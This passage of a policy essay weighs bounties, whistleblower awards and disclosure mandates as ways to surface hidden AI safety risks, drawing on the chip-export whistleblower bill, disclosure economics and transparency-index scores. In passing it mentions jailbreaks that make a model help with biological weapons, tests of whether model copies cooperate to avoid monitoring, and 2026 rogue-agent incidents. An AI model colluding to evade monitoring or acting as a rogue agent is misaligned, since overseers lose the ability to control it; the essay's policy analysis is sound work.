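| Outsider looking for the internal log | $500,000 | 2% | $25 million |
| The same outsider after the developer restricts access to the log | $500,000 | 0.5% | $100 million |
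| Employee who already has the log | $3 million in lost stock and pay | 60% | $5 million |

Restricting access might cost the developer $50,000 in staff time, and it raises the reward an outsider would need by $75 million. If the fact is worth $10 million to the public, no sensible sponsor will pay that much.

Getting a hidden fact from an employee is much cheaper because the employee already knows it. The cost is what the employee gives up by talking, which can be a lot. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but nobody could have counted on that.

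A developer can raise this price too. Suppose it was going to grant the employee another $4 million of stock anyway, and it adds a clause that cancels the grant if the employee talks. The employee now stands to lose $7 million and needs a bounty of about $11.7 million. That is more than the fact is worth to the public, so the log stays hidden.

If the developer obeyed, a mandate would get the log for little more than the cost of copying it. A defender of bounties would say that this is a big assumption, since a company that works so hard to silence its staff may also leave the event out of its incident report. The defender could add that some people will talk for far less than the formula requires, because they are frightened or angry, or think it is right. Kokotajlo, for example, was prepared to lose the money without any bounty.

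### Abuses and the defenders' replies

A developer that runs its own bounty decides what to pay and which flaws count. OpenAI's top bug bounty payout is now $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is less than a tenth of what Kokotajlo risked, though it may be generous for a software flaw. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks from its public program, though the company runs private campaigns on some of them, such as those involving biological risks. An independent sponsor can set different payouts and cover different flaws, but it has to guess how much to pay for a hidden fact. In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes starting the bounty low and raising it slowly as time passes after the offence. The sponsor then pays little for easy cases, and the bounty on a hard case rises until somebody takes it.

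**False claims.** Internal logs are easy to forge, and a large prize will attract forgers. Hanson would make hunters pay for any harm they cause and expects rival hunters to profit by exposing dishonest ones. Bet On It's *Bambauer Contra BS* outlines a scheme for news in which the publisher puts $10,000 in escrow and challengers have to bear costs of their own. Such costs also discourage honest people. If the employee in the example had to put down a $500,000 deposit and would lose it in the 40 percent of cases where the panel rejects the evidence, the smallest workable bounty would rise from $5 million to about $5.3 million. Few employees could afford the deposit.

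Who judges a claim matters as much as the deposit. According to AEI commentary on truth bounties, retired judges would be credible but expensive, while experts know the subject but many people already distrust them. In AI, the people best able to authenticate a log have often worked for one of the developers or hope to.

Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the bounty is $3 million. A hunter with good evidence can offer the insurer silence for $6 million, which leaves both better off than a trial would, but the public learns nothing. Hanson recognises this and lists the obstacles to such a deal. Another hunter may find the same evidence, the seller may be bluffing or secretly recording the conversation, and someone who has paid once may have to pay again. When the fine is more than about three times the bounty, he would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers.

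Under the ban, a hunter who sees an offence coming could no longer warn the insurer, and would do better to wait for the offence and collect the bounty. Hanson accepts this and relies on insurers to prevent offences. Losing these early warnings is serious with AI, since the most valuable warning comes before a dangerous model is released. A prize fund has a different weakness. It imposes no fine, but the developer can still outbid it, and a company facing a ruined product launch may have much more to spend than a charity.

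**Staged violations.** An engineer could plant a flaw and have a friend report it. Offenders might also report themselves to collect the bounty, which Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* argues can make sense once. Hanson would pay no bounty to offenders who confess, but would lower their fine if they confess quickly. A staged flaw is harder to deal with, because the panel would have to work out who introduced it, probably from records that only the developer holds.

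A bounty that rises over time gives the finder a reason to delay reporting. Suppose a bounty stands at $3 million and grows by $100,000 a month. If a rival has a 5 percent chance of claiming it in the next month, waiting costs the finder $150,000 on average and gains $100,000, so the finder reports now. If the rival's chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is only $30,000, so the finder waits. Competition therefore discourages waiting when many people can find a flaw, but not when the evidence is a log that only three employees have seen. The sponsor could keep the bounty flat, but would then have to guess the right price at the start.

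Employees who sell internal documents may break their contracts and reveal valuable trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that, under a treaty, insiders could give inspectors a general description of a possible violation and enough information to investigate it, but could not hand over models, data or code. This protects secrets well when inspectors have the power to investigate. A private prize fund has no such power, so it would have to accept weaker evidence or ask for the documents.

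If a bounty hunter finds a way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, a criminal group may offer more for it than the bounty's sponsor. Rethink Priorities suggests giving private access only to vetted hunters with a good record. Its *AI Safety Bounties* report also allows for ending bounties if models become so capable that the search itself is too risky, which it describes as possible but unlikely. The criminal market exists with or without legal bounties, so a bounty adds to the risk mainly when it leads people to flaws they would not otherwise have looked for.

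### Who defends replacement

Few people, if any, argue that rewards should fully replace safety disclosure by AI developers. Writers who have applied the idea of bounties to AI mostly have other goals. *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a partly joking post on LessWrong, imagines an Arkansas law meant to stop work on advanced AI by fining people $1,000 for doing it and giving the money to whoever turns them in. The post notes that each new colleague is one more person who might report the whole team, and that a serious version would need a much larger fine.

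The website Extinction Bounties develops the idea at greater length and proposes fines equal to the expected harm, so that a developer loses money by taking shortcuts on safety. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* discusses the problems of collusion, false tips and chilling effects, and says that any real version would need democratic deliberation and statutory authority. Hanson, too, leaves it to the state to decide what counts as a crime, and his proposal replaces only the people who enforce the law.

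Proposals aimed at AI insiders also depend on rules. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, conclude from past cases that whistleblower programmes work better if they pay. But they recommend such programmes as a way to uncover breaches of AI regulations, so those regulations would have to exist first.

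## The case for using rewards to enforce disclosure rules

Some supporters of awards want to keep disclosure laws and use awards to help enforce them. The law sets out what a developer must disclose, and the award gives insiders a reason to report a developer that doesn't comply. Beri and Baker call whistleblower programmes a potential "force multiplier" for AI regulation, since every rule is more effective when breaches are easier to discover.

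### Awards depend on duties

A whistleblower award is usually a share of a penalty, so there is usually no award unless someone has violated a legal duty. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes a case from finance. In the years after the 2008 crisis, Merrill Lynch illegally used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of its customers' funds for its own trading. Insiders told the SEC, and in 2016 Merrill paid a $415 million settlement. Two years later, the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a combined $83 million, a fifth of the settlement. If the law had let brokers use customers' money this way, there would have been no penalty, and the whistleblowers would have received no award.

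Many dangerous facts about AI are in that position. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model, with a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of a law or regulation, so it would not protect an employee who warned the government about this release unless the company had broken a rule. An award would be even harder to get, because the state would also have to impose a fine and collect it.

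A disclosure duty can give the employee a violation to report without banning the release. If the law requires the company to publish its test results and it leaves this one out, the omission is a violation even if the danger remains lawful. The employee has the test report and can compare it with what the company published.

The duty also helps protect employees from trade secret lawsuits. LawAI explains that since 2016, a federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who takes a worrying but lawful test result to a government agency could therefore be sued, but would have a defence if they took the same document there to show that the company broke a disclosure rule.

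Legislators can protect people who report dangers that break no law without creating a new duty for companies. Illinois's general whistleblower law covers employees who believe in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. LawAI recommends a similar standard for AI. This protection would help employees keep their jobs after giving a warning, but it wouldn't produce a fine that could pay for an award.

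### Making broken commitments punishable

Suppose a developer skips a test for biological weapons risks that its safety framework promises, then publishes a report saying it ran the test on time. When frameworks were voluntary, an employee who exposed this might have embarrassed the company, but the company would not have broken any law on frameworks.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer in this position may have committed two violations by failing to follow its own framework and making a false statement about its compliance. The attorney general could seek up to $2 million. If California paid awards of up to 30 percent of the penalty, the employee could receive up to $600,000, but SB 53 only protects employees and does not offer awards.

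A ban on false safety statements suits an award programme because the evidence is fairly simple. An investigator can compare the company's published claim with its test log without having to determine how dangerous the model was. Some cases will still be hard because SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might argue that its engineers honestly believed a shortened test was enough.

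The ban also covers only some subjects. While SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI gave the example of a company that lies about test results for a model that gives expert guidance on conventional explosives. LawAI thought the law would probably not protect an employee who reported this, because the bill covered only four specified routes to harm. The final act doesn't list conventional explosives either. The lie might still break the law if it misrepresented the company's compliance with its framework, but only if the company had chosen to cover explosives in that framework.

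A law that banned false statements but required no disclosure would also be easy to avoid. A developer could stop making promises and publish less about its tests, leaving employees with little to compare with the internal record. California partly prevents this by requiring a framework on ten topics and a report on each new model. A company can still write vague promises, and higher penalties would give it more reason to, since precise promises would become more expensive to break. An award programme therefore works best with a law that both enforces promises and sets some minimum content for them.

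### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Senate has passed an award programme for a related problem, the smuggling of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces American limits on exporting advanced chips to China. In June 2025, Grunewald reported that one export control officer was responsible for investigations and inspections across Southeast Asia and Australasia.

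An agency with so few people can miss large violations. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of finished chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The violation was discovered only when an independent research firm took a Huawei chip apart and recognised TSMC's work. Employees of the companies involved could have known much earlier.

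Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025. Under the version that passed, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, an award would work as follows:

1. A person sends BIS original information about a possible export violation. Foreigners qualify, but people on certain sanctions lists don't, and neither do federal employees doing their jobs. The report can be anonymous, though BIS may ask for a name before it pays.
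2. Within 60 days, BIS decides whether the report is credible. If so, it must open a formal investigation.
3. If the information leads to a fine, the Secretary of Commerce may award the person between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Only information given under penalty of perjury can earn an award.
4. The money comes from a fund into which the government pays the fines from such cases.

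An employer may not retaliate. An employee who loses a job for reporting could sue for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.

The awards could be very large because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction. For a $100 million shipment, the maximum fine is $200 million and the award would be between $20 million and $60 million. IAPS calculates that the Huawei case, in which TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, could have produced a $300 million award.

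Representative Thomas Kean introduced a House version in late 2025. Its terms differ from the Senate version's in ways that matter to someone deciding whether to report.

| | Senate bill, as passed | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fine needed for an award | Any amount | More than $1 million |
| Is payment required? | No, the Secretary "may" pay | Yes, the Secretary "shall" pay |
| Size of award | 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected | The same |
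| Updates to the whistleblower | Within 90 days, then at least every 90 days | Within 60 days, then at least every 180 days |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* excludes small cases but promises payment in large ones, while the Senate text covers small cases but lets the Secretary refuse to pay anyone. An insider about to give up a career would probably prefer the House version. Speed matters too. Grunewald warns that few people will take the risk if the reward might come only after a decade of uncertainty. The Senate bill of April 2025 gave BIS 180 days to finish most investigations, but the version that passed requires only that BIS finish in a reasonable amount of time.

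The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of Kean's bill by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to the legislative tracker wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own bill unanimously on May 20, and the House then held that bill at the desk instead of sending it to a committee. In July, Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that senators were adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and the whistleblower act was not among them. In August, conservative groups pressed House leaders to keep those three bills in the final defence bill despite White House opposition, according to Semafor.

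**What an AI programme could copy.** The act's design addresses a common worry that rewards will lead people to stage violations. If two conspirators arrange a breach that brings a $10 million fine, the award is at most $3 million, so together they lose at least $7 million. An employee could still profit by causing an employer to break the rules and then reporting the breach, but Grunewald knows of no such case in other successful programmes.

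Other parts of the act would need changing. It generally bars awards to certain compliance officers and auditors for what they learn through their work, unless they raised the matter inside the company at least 120 days earlier. For AI, outside evaluators and auditors may be among the few people who have seen the evidence, and a company can release a model well within 120 days. The act waives the bar when someone reasonably believes reporting is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm", and an AI version should extend this exception to death and injury.

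Funding would be another difficulty. By Grunewald's count, BIS penalties have totalled a median of about $13 million a year since 1996, so the chip programme would have some money from the start. California's penalties date only from January 2026 and have a low limit, so an award office there would probably need money from the state budget. IAPS also worries that an agency that can spend fines on its own enforcement work might start seeking unjust ones, so it would let the fund pay only for awards and running the programme.

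Finally, an award based on a share of the fine works only if the government can collect a fine. Many chip smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where American officials may need help from a foreign government to collect anything, so insiders at these firms have little financial reason to report them. Large AI developers are easier to fine, but SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report an incident, so a share of the penalty would be worth nothing to insiders at those companies.

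### How large the penalty must be

Export fines grow with the value of the shipment, but SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, however much the developer gains, so a 30 percent award for one violation would be at most $300,000. The usual American threshold, which the SEC applies and the House chip bill copies, allows awards only when the penalty is more than $1 million. Under that threshold, the whistleblower would get nothing unless the case involved at least two violations.

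Now suppose an insider would lose $2 million in equity by reporting a violation, and has a 25 percent chance of receiving an award. The 25 percent is an assumption, chosen only to show how the calculation works. The break-even rule for bounties applies here too, except that the reward is a share of the penalty:

0.25 × 0.30 × penalty = $2 million

The penalty must be about $27 million, equal to California's maximum for 27 separate violations. A single violation would give the insider an average return of $75,000, even with no threshold. The required penalty depends heavily on the assumptions.

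| Chance of receiving an award | Penalty needed if the award is 10 percent | Penalty needed if the award is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | $67 million |
| 25% | $80 million | $27 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $13 million |
| 100% | $20 million | $7 million |

Even an insider who was certain to win would need a penalty of almost $7 million. New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations is also too low. The European Union's limit is much higher for large companies. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover up to $300 million, and if it paid 30 percent of the maximum fine to the insider, the award would be $90 million. A 25 percent chance of winning that award would be worth more than $22 million on average.

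Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers should receive a larger share of the penalty than the 30 percent that the SEC can pay, unless the penalties are already high enough. They reason that the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and what the insider loses by reporting it. Both, they say, are unusually large in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But an award based on SB 53 would be too small even with a larger share. If the state gave the insider the whole $1 million penalty, a 25 percent chance of receiving it would be worth $250,000. Beri and Baker would also keep the award below the full penalty, so that a company and an employee can't profit by breaking the law together.

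A higher penalty would both fund the award and make breaking the law less profitable. Suppose a developer expects to make $20 million by launching a month early without a required test. A $1 million fine won't deter it even if an employee is certain to report it, though damage to its reputation might. Beri and Baker therefore want penalties high enough to cancel the expected gain from breaking the law. They also warn that suddenly introducing very large penalties and awards could make companies resist other rules, such as audits.

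The calculation assumes that the insider is certain to lose the whole $2 million. If anonymity and a strong ban on retaliation cut the chance of losing the equity to one in ten, the average loss falls to $200,000, and a penalty of $2.7 million is enough. These protections are worth $1.8 million to the insider, or 24 times the average value of an award for one SB 53 violation. With penalties as low as California's, legislators would do more for most insiders by strengthening protections than by adding an award. A small award may still help with legal fees for people who would report at a loss anyway.

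### Replies from supporters of replacement

Someone who wants rewards instead of disclosure mandates could accept that awards need a legal duty but argue that a law other than an AI disclosure law can supply it. Fraud law already forbids companies to lie to investors, and the SEC pays for information about such fraud. A developer that raised money by falsely claiming to have passed its safety tests could face an SEC penalty even without SB 53. LawAI describes a different use of existing securities rules, in which lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC in 2024 to argue that the company's nondisclosure agreements were illegal.

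Employees could also earn rewards under the False Claims Act of 1863, which lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Grunewald reports that these suits produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion that the government recovered under the act in 2022. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency and lied about tests that the contract required, an employee who sued might collect far more than 30 percent of an SB 53 penalty. The legal basis for such suits became less certain in 2024, when a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional. The government appealed the decision.

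These laws cover many broken commitments, which weakens the claim that awards need new disclosure rules. They help much less when the developer has said nothing. Fraud law mainly punishes false or misleading statements, and a company that never mentions an alarming test may not have made any such statement. Fraud law also protects the people who were deceived, usually investors or the government as a customer, so a lie about biological weapons may not count as securities fraud if investors would have bought the shares anyway.

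Contracts can fill part of the gap. A bank that buys access to a model can require the developer to report safety failures, and sue if it doesn't. But the bank keeps the damages, so an insider who reveals a failure gets nothing unless the contract also promises a reward. Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker, which gives lawyers who work for a share of the damages a reason to look for internal documents. But they can usually do so only after someone has been hurt, which would be too late for the dangers that worry AI legislators most.

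A private fund can pay without a violation, so it could reward the employee in LawAI's example even if the release was legal. This is the best reply to the claim that rewards depend on duties, which applies only to awards paid out of penalties. But a private fund can't give its sources the legal protection that a government programme can. The federal immunity for trade secrets would not cover an employee who sold a test report to a charity. The employee could lose their equity and be sued, which raises the price the fund has to pay.

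A legislature could combine the two approaches by paying for information about serious dangers out of the state budget, even when there was no violation, and legally protecting anyone who reports to the state. It would have to decide how much to pay for each fact, since there would be no fine to take a percentage of. Officials also couldn't make the developer confirm the fact or hand over the rest of the record unless the legislature gave them that power by law.

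## Would developers disclose bad safety news without a law?

If developers voluntarily published alarming test results, neither mandates nor rewards would be necessary. Supporters of mandates expect developers to withhold such results, but the theory of unraveling suggests they would publish them. If buyers assume that a company that stays silent has the worst results, even a company with poor results does better to publish.

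### How silence unravels

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* set out the theory in 1981. In a simple version, every AI developer has run the same safety test on its model, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). Customers can't see the scores, so they pay for each model according to the score they expect it to have. A developer can prove its score for free or say nothing, but it can't fake a score.

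If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model is average and pay as if it scored 0.5. A developer that scored 0.9 can charge more by publishing, so it does, and so does everyone else above 0.5. Customers can then infer that the silent developers all scored below 0.5, so they pay them as if they scored 0.25. A developer that scored 0.4 benefited from silence at first, but now it gains by publishing too. After five rounds, only developers below about 0.03 are still silent.

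If every developer scoring below some t stays silent, customers value silent developers at t/2, so a developer just below t could earn almost twice as much by publishing its score. The process therefore stops only at t = 0, where every developer discloses except perhaps the very worst, which has nothing to gain either way.

The argument doesn't rely on developers' honesty or public spirit, but it does require that every developer have a safety result and that customers know it has one. Publishing the result must be free, and the proof must be convincing. Customers must also care about the result and work out what a developer's silence means. All of these conditions are hard to meet in frontier AI.

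### When a silent developer may have nothing to report

Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone knows the firm has information in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Without that assumption, a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test.

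Suppose only a share p of developers has run the test, and customers can't tell which. Developers with results below t keep quiet. The silent group therefore contains the 1 − p who have no results, whose models would score 0.5 on average, and a further p × t who are hiding results that average t/2. Customers value silence at the average of the whole group:

((1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2) / ((1 − p) + p × t)

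A developer that scored exactly t must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this average has to equal t. Solving for t gives:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If half the developers have results, t, the score below which they stay silent, is about 0.41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 then have nothing to report and 207 are hiding a score below 0.41. Customers pay a silent developer as if it had scored 0.41, so the 207 would be paid less if they disclosed and have no reason to do so.

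| Share of developers with results | Scores that stay hidden | Developers hiding a result, per 1,000 | Developers with no result, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 207 | 500 |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 216 | 100 |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90 | 10 |

As testing spreads from half the industry to three-quarters, the number of hidden bad results rises, even though customers become more suspicious. That number falls only when testing is nearly universal, and the results that stay hidden are always the worst ones.

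The share p depends on the fact in question. Customers can safely assume that a developer has measured how well its model writes code, so silence about that looks bad. They can't safely assume that it has run an unusual test, such as whether many copies of a model will work together to avoid monitoring. The problem is worse for incidents inside the company. Most developers that report no incident in a given month probably had none, so customers barely mark down one that hid an incident.

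A fairly light law could restart the unraveling. If every developer had to state truthfully which tests it had run, but not the results, customers would know to be suspicious when a developer had run a test and not published the result. Someone would still have to check the statements, though, and a developer could avoid suspicion by not running the test.

### The cost of speaking

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia showed that unraveling also stops early when publishing has a cost. If every developer has a result, as before, and publishing it costs c on the same scale as the score, a developer with score t breaks even when t − c = t/2, or t = 2c. If publishing costs a tenth of what a perfect score is worth, every developer scoring below 0.2 stays silent.

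AI developers do face these costs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that reporting risks could expose a company to more liability and more lawsuits. Google told the Index's researchers that exact figures for training compute, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models. Verrecchia assumes that disclosure costs the same whatever the result, but legal costs are probably higher for bad results, because plaintiffs could use a published test showing that a model gives dangerous advice as evidence against its developer.

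Customers may also value only a fraction w of what the score measures, because most of the danger falls on other people. Developers then gain less from publishing, and the break-even score rises to t = 2c/w. If c is 0.1, developers hide scores below 0.2 when customers care about all of the danger and below 0.4 when they care about half of it. When customers care about only a fifth, t reaches 1 and even the safest developer doesn't publish.

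Market pressure may therefore lead developers to disclose results on dangers to their own customers, such as leaks of a bank's account data, but withhold results on pathogens, which is the reverse of what AI legislators want.

### What people make of silence

Even customers who care have to draw the right conclusion when a company says nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to share it with a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders how they thought receivers would act, and asked receivers for their own beliefs.

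Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback.

To see why this stops the unraveling, suppose the private fact is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the sender wants the receiver to guess high. If unraveling were complete, only a sender with a 1 would stay silent, so the receiver should respond to silence by guessing 1. But if receivers are too trusting and respond to silence by guessing 2.5, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by saying nothing, and they stay silent because they correctly expect receivers to make this mistake.

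How far this carries over to AI depends on who is interpreting a developer's silence. A large company or an insurer can employ people to ask what a developer has left out, and should be harder to fool than a participant in a short experiment. However, rare disasters provide little feedback. Someone who buys disappointing software every few months can learn to distrust missing test results, but learning the same lesson about pathogen risks could take a disaster. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". For AI, a cheap way to do this would be to publish a table of the questions each developer has declined to answer.

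### Could a mandate discourage testing?

The arguments so far concern results that a developer already has. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines how disclosure rules affect whether firms test at all. Each firm in the paper's model doesn't know at first how much harm its product will do, but can pay to find out. Under voluntary disclosure, it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, whereas a mandate would make it publish the bad result and lose sales. In the model, testing is therefore worth more to a firm without a mandate, and more firms do it.

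Suppose a test is equally likely to go well or badly. The invented figures below are the developer's profits before subtracting the cost of the test. Without a mandate, customers pay a silent developer slightly less because it might be hiding a bad result.

| | With a mandate | Without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | $14 million | $14 million |
| Bad result | $4 million, after publishing it | $7 million, after hiding it |
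| No test | $8 million | $7 million |
| Average gain from testing | $1 million | $3.5 million |

If the test costs $2 million, the developer runs it only when there is no mandate. The public then hears only the good results, but under the mandate it would have heard nothing. If the test costs $500,000, the developer runs it either way, and the mandate is better because the public learns the bad results too. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either system can serve the public better.

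Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure is weaker when the public mainly needs warnings. In their model, voluntary disclosure is beneficial because good news reaches customers more often, so more people buy safe products. Hearing more often that an AI model can't help build a weapon is useful, but less useful than learning that one can. On the other hand, the firms in their basic model can't reduce the risks they discover, while an AI developer can often repair a flaw before release. Skipping a test could therefore do more harm than Polinsky and Shavell allow for, even if the developer would have kept the result secret.

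Supporters of mandates can reply that the law should require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a disclosure mandate would be better if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test whether the cables last. Mattress makers must test fire resistance for 30 minutes but need not check whether the smoke is toxic.

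California's law has the same problem. Large developers choose their own tests, so a company that fears the result can choose an easy one. It might ask the model a few questions in one session, even though a serious attacker would give the model software tools and a week to work. But developers can't remain entirely ignorant, because they have to study what their models can do in order to sell them, and some of that work will turn up dangerous abilities even if no one is looking for them.

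Strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm its product causes, would in theory make it unimportant whether developers disclose risks. Customers who know they will receive full compensation don't need to know the risk, and the company builds the expected cost into its price. This works for a faulty toaster, but it fails if a disaster costs more than the developer owns or if the victims can't prove which model was involved.

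The argument that mandatory disclosure discourages testing gives little support to replacing mandates with rewards, because whistleblower awards also discourage testing by making buried results more likely to come out. Anyone who takes this problem seriously should oppose both mandates and awards. Bug bounties are an exception because outsiders run the tests. They may even encourage the developer to test more, so that it finds flaws first.

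### What developers have published by choice

The best long-running measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. It gives developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public. Most of these, such as energy use, the sources of training data and the number of users, have little to do with danger. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies, each on its main model. The researchers finished it just before California's law took effect and thought the EU's rules had so far made little difference, so the scores show fairly well what companies publish voluntarily.

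The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, a record for the index, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The table gives the scores of IBM and six other large companies, and the points they earned in the latest edition for information on risks and on safeguards.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Risks (out of 5) | Safeguards (out of 5) |
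|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The fall since 2024 was probably smaller than it looks. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added companies that disclose little. The earlier rise was also partly due to a change in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and each company used its report to publish new information on almost 17 indicators on average. Asking companies to report and ranking them publicly evidently had some effect, but it did not last. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 74 percent of the companies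 it approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, and only 30 percent in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but later stopped doing so. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how the company detected and banned people who misused the model, while the later card for o3 gave far less detail. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 described the behaviours the company restricted, but Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Anthropic answered that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary.

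Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. The index gives no credit for results published later. Google did not earn the point, despite its warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

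Developers thus publish results that help sales much more readily than results that might hurt them, as Dye's theory predicts. But the figures would fit equally well if some of the nine companies without timely risk results had never run the tests. Neither customers nor anyone compiling an index from public documents can tell those companies from ones that ran the tests and disliked the results.

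A developer can also publish a risk test without publishing bad news. IBM was the only company to release enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation. Its scores for seven kinds of harm ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, on a scale where higher is better. Other developers' risk results are harder to check. This weakens another condition for unraveling, because a safe developer can't easily prove that it is safe.

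**Business customers.** Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so want more information about it. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy for this reason. This is decent evidence that companies disclose more when customers want them to. However, Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, and much of IBM's lead comes from publishing details of its data and computing. IBM also said one of its models cost $10 million, so its record is weak evidence of what a company would do with alarming results from a frontier model.

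The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. A developer with those incentives will publish enough to look respectable but may leave out its worst result.

Developers sometimes publish bad news voluntarily. In early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave warnings about their models before any American law required them to, and none of the warnings helped the companies look harmless. But the warnings may have impressed some readers with the models' abilities, and they concerned dangers that outside researchers were already testing for.

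GovAI found that AI companies also made some of the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 public. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European authorities, perhaps without being required to. Hugging Face could have disclosed the breach itself, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. Unraveling works best when outsiders already know that there is something to disclose. A developer doesn't face the same pressure to disclose an incident that stays within its own systems, and CalMatters' finding that few companies regularly report incidents suggests that most don't feel such pressure.

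### Evidence that would settle it

A better index wouldn't settle the question, because it would still cover only what companies publish. Someone with access to the developers' files would have to list every risk test the developers ran in 2025, before the state laws applied, and record which results were published voluntarily. The case for a mandate would be much weaker if developers published alarming results about as often and as quickly as reassuring ones. If they published nine in ten of the reassuring results but three in ten of the alarming ones, a legislature would have reason to stop relying on unraveling. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could do this count if the state asked them to, and could publish totals without naming companies.

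The same files could be used to test Polinsky and Shavell's worry. If the number of serious risk tests per model fell after the laws took effect, or developers switched to easier ones, the mandates would be discouraging some of the testing whose results they were meant to make public. Published system cards can't show this, because a company may list more of the tests it was already running. Comparing developers just above and just below California's $500 million revenue line would help in principle, but there are too few to give a reliable result.

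## What disclosure mandates achieved in securities markets and in safety

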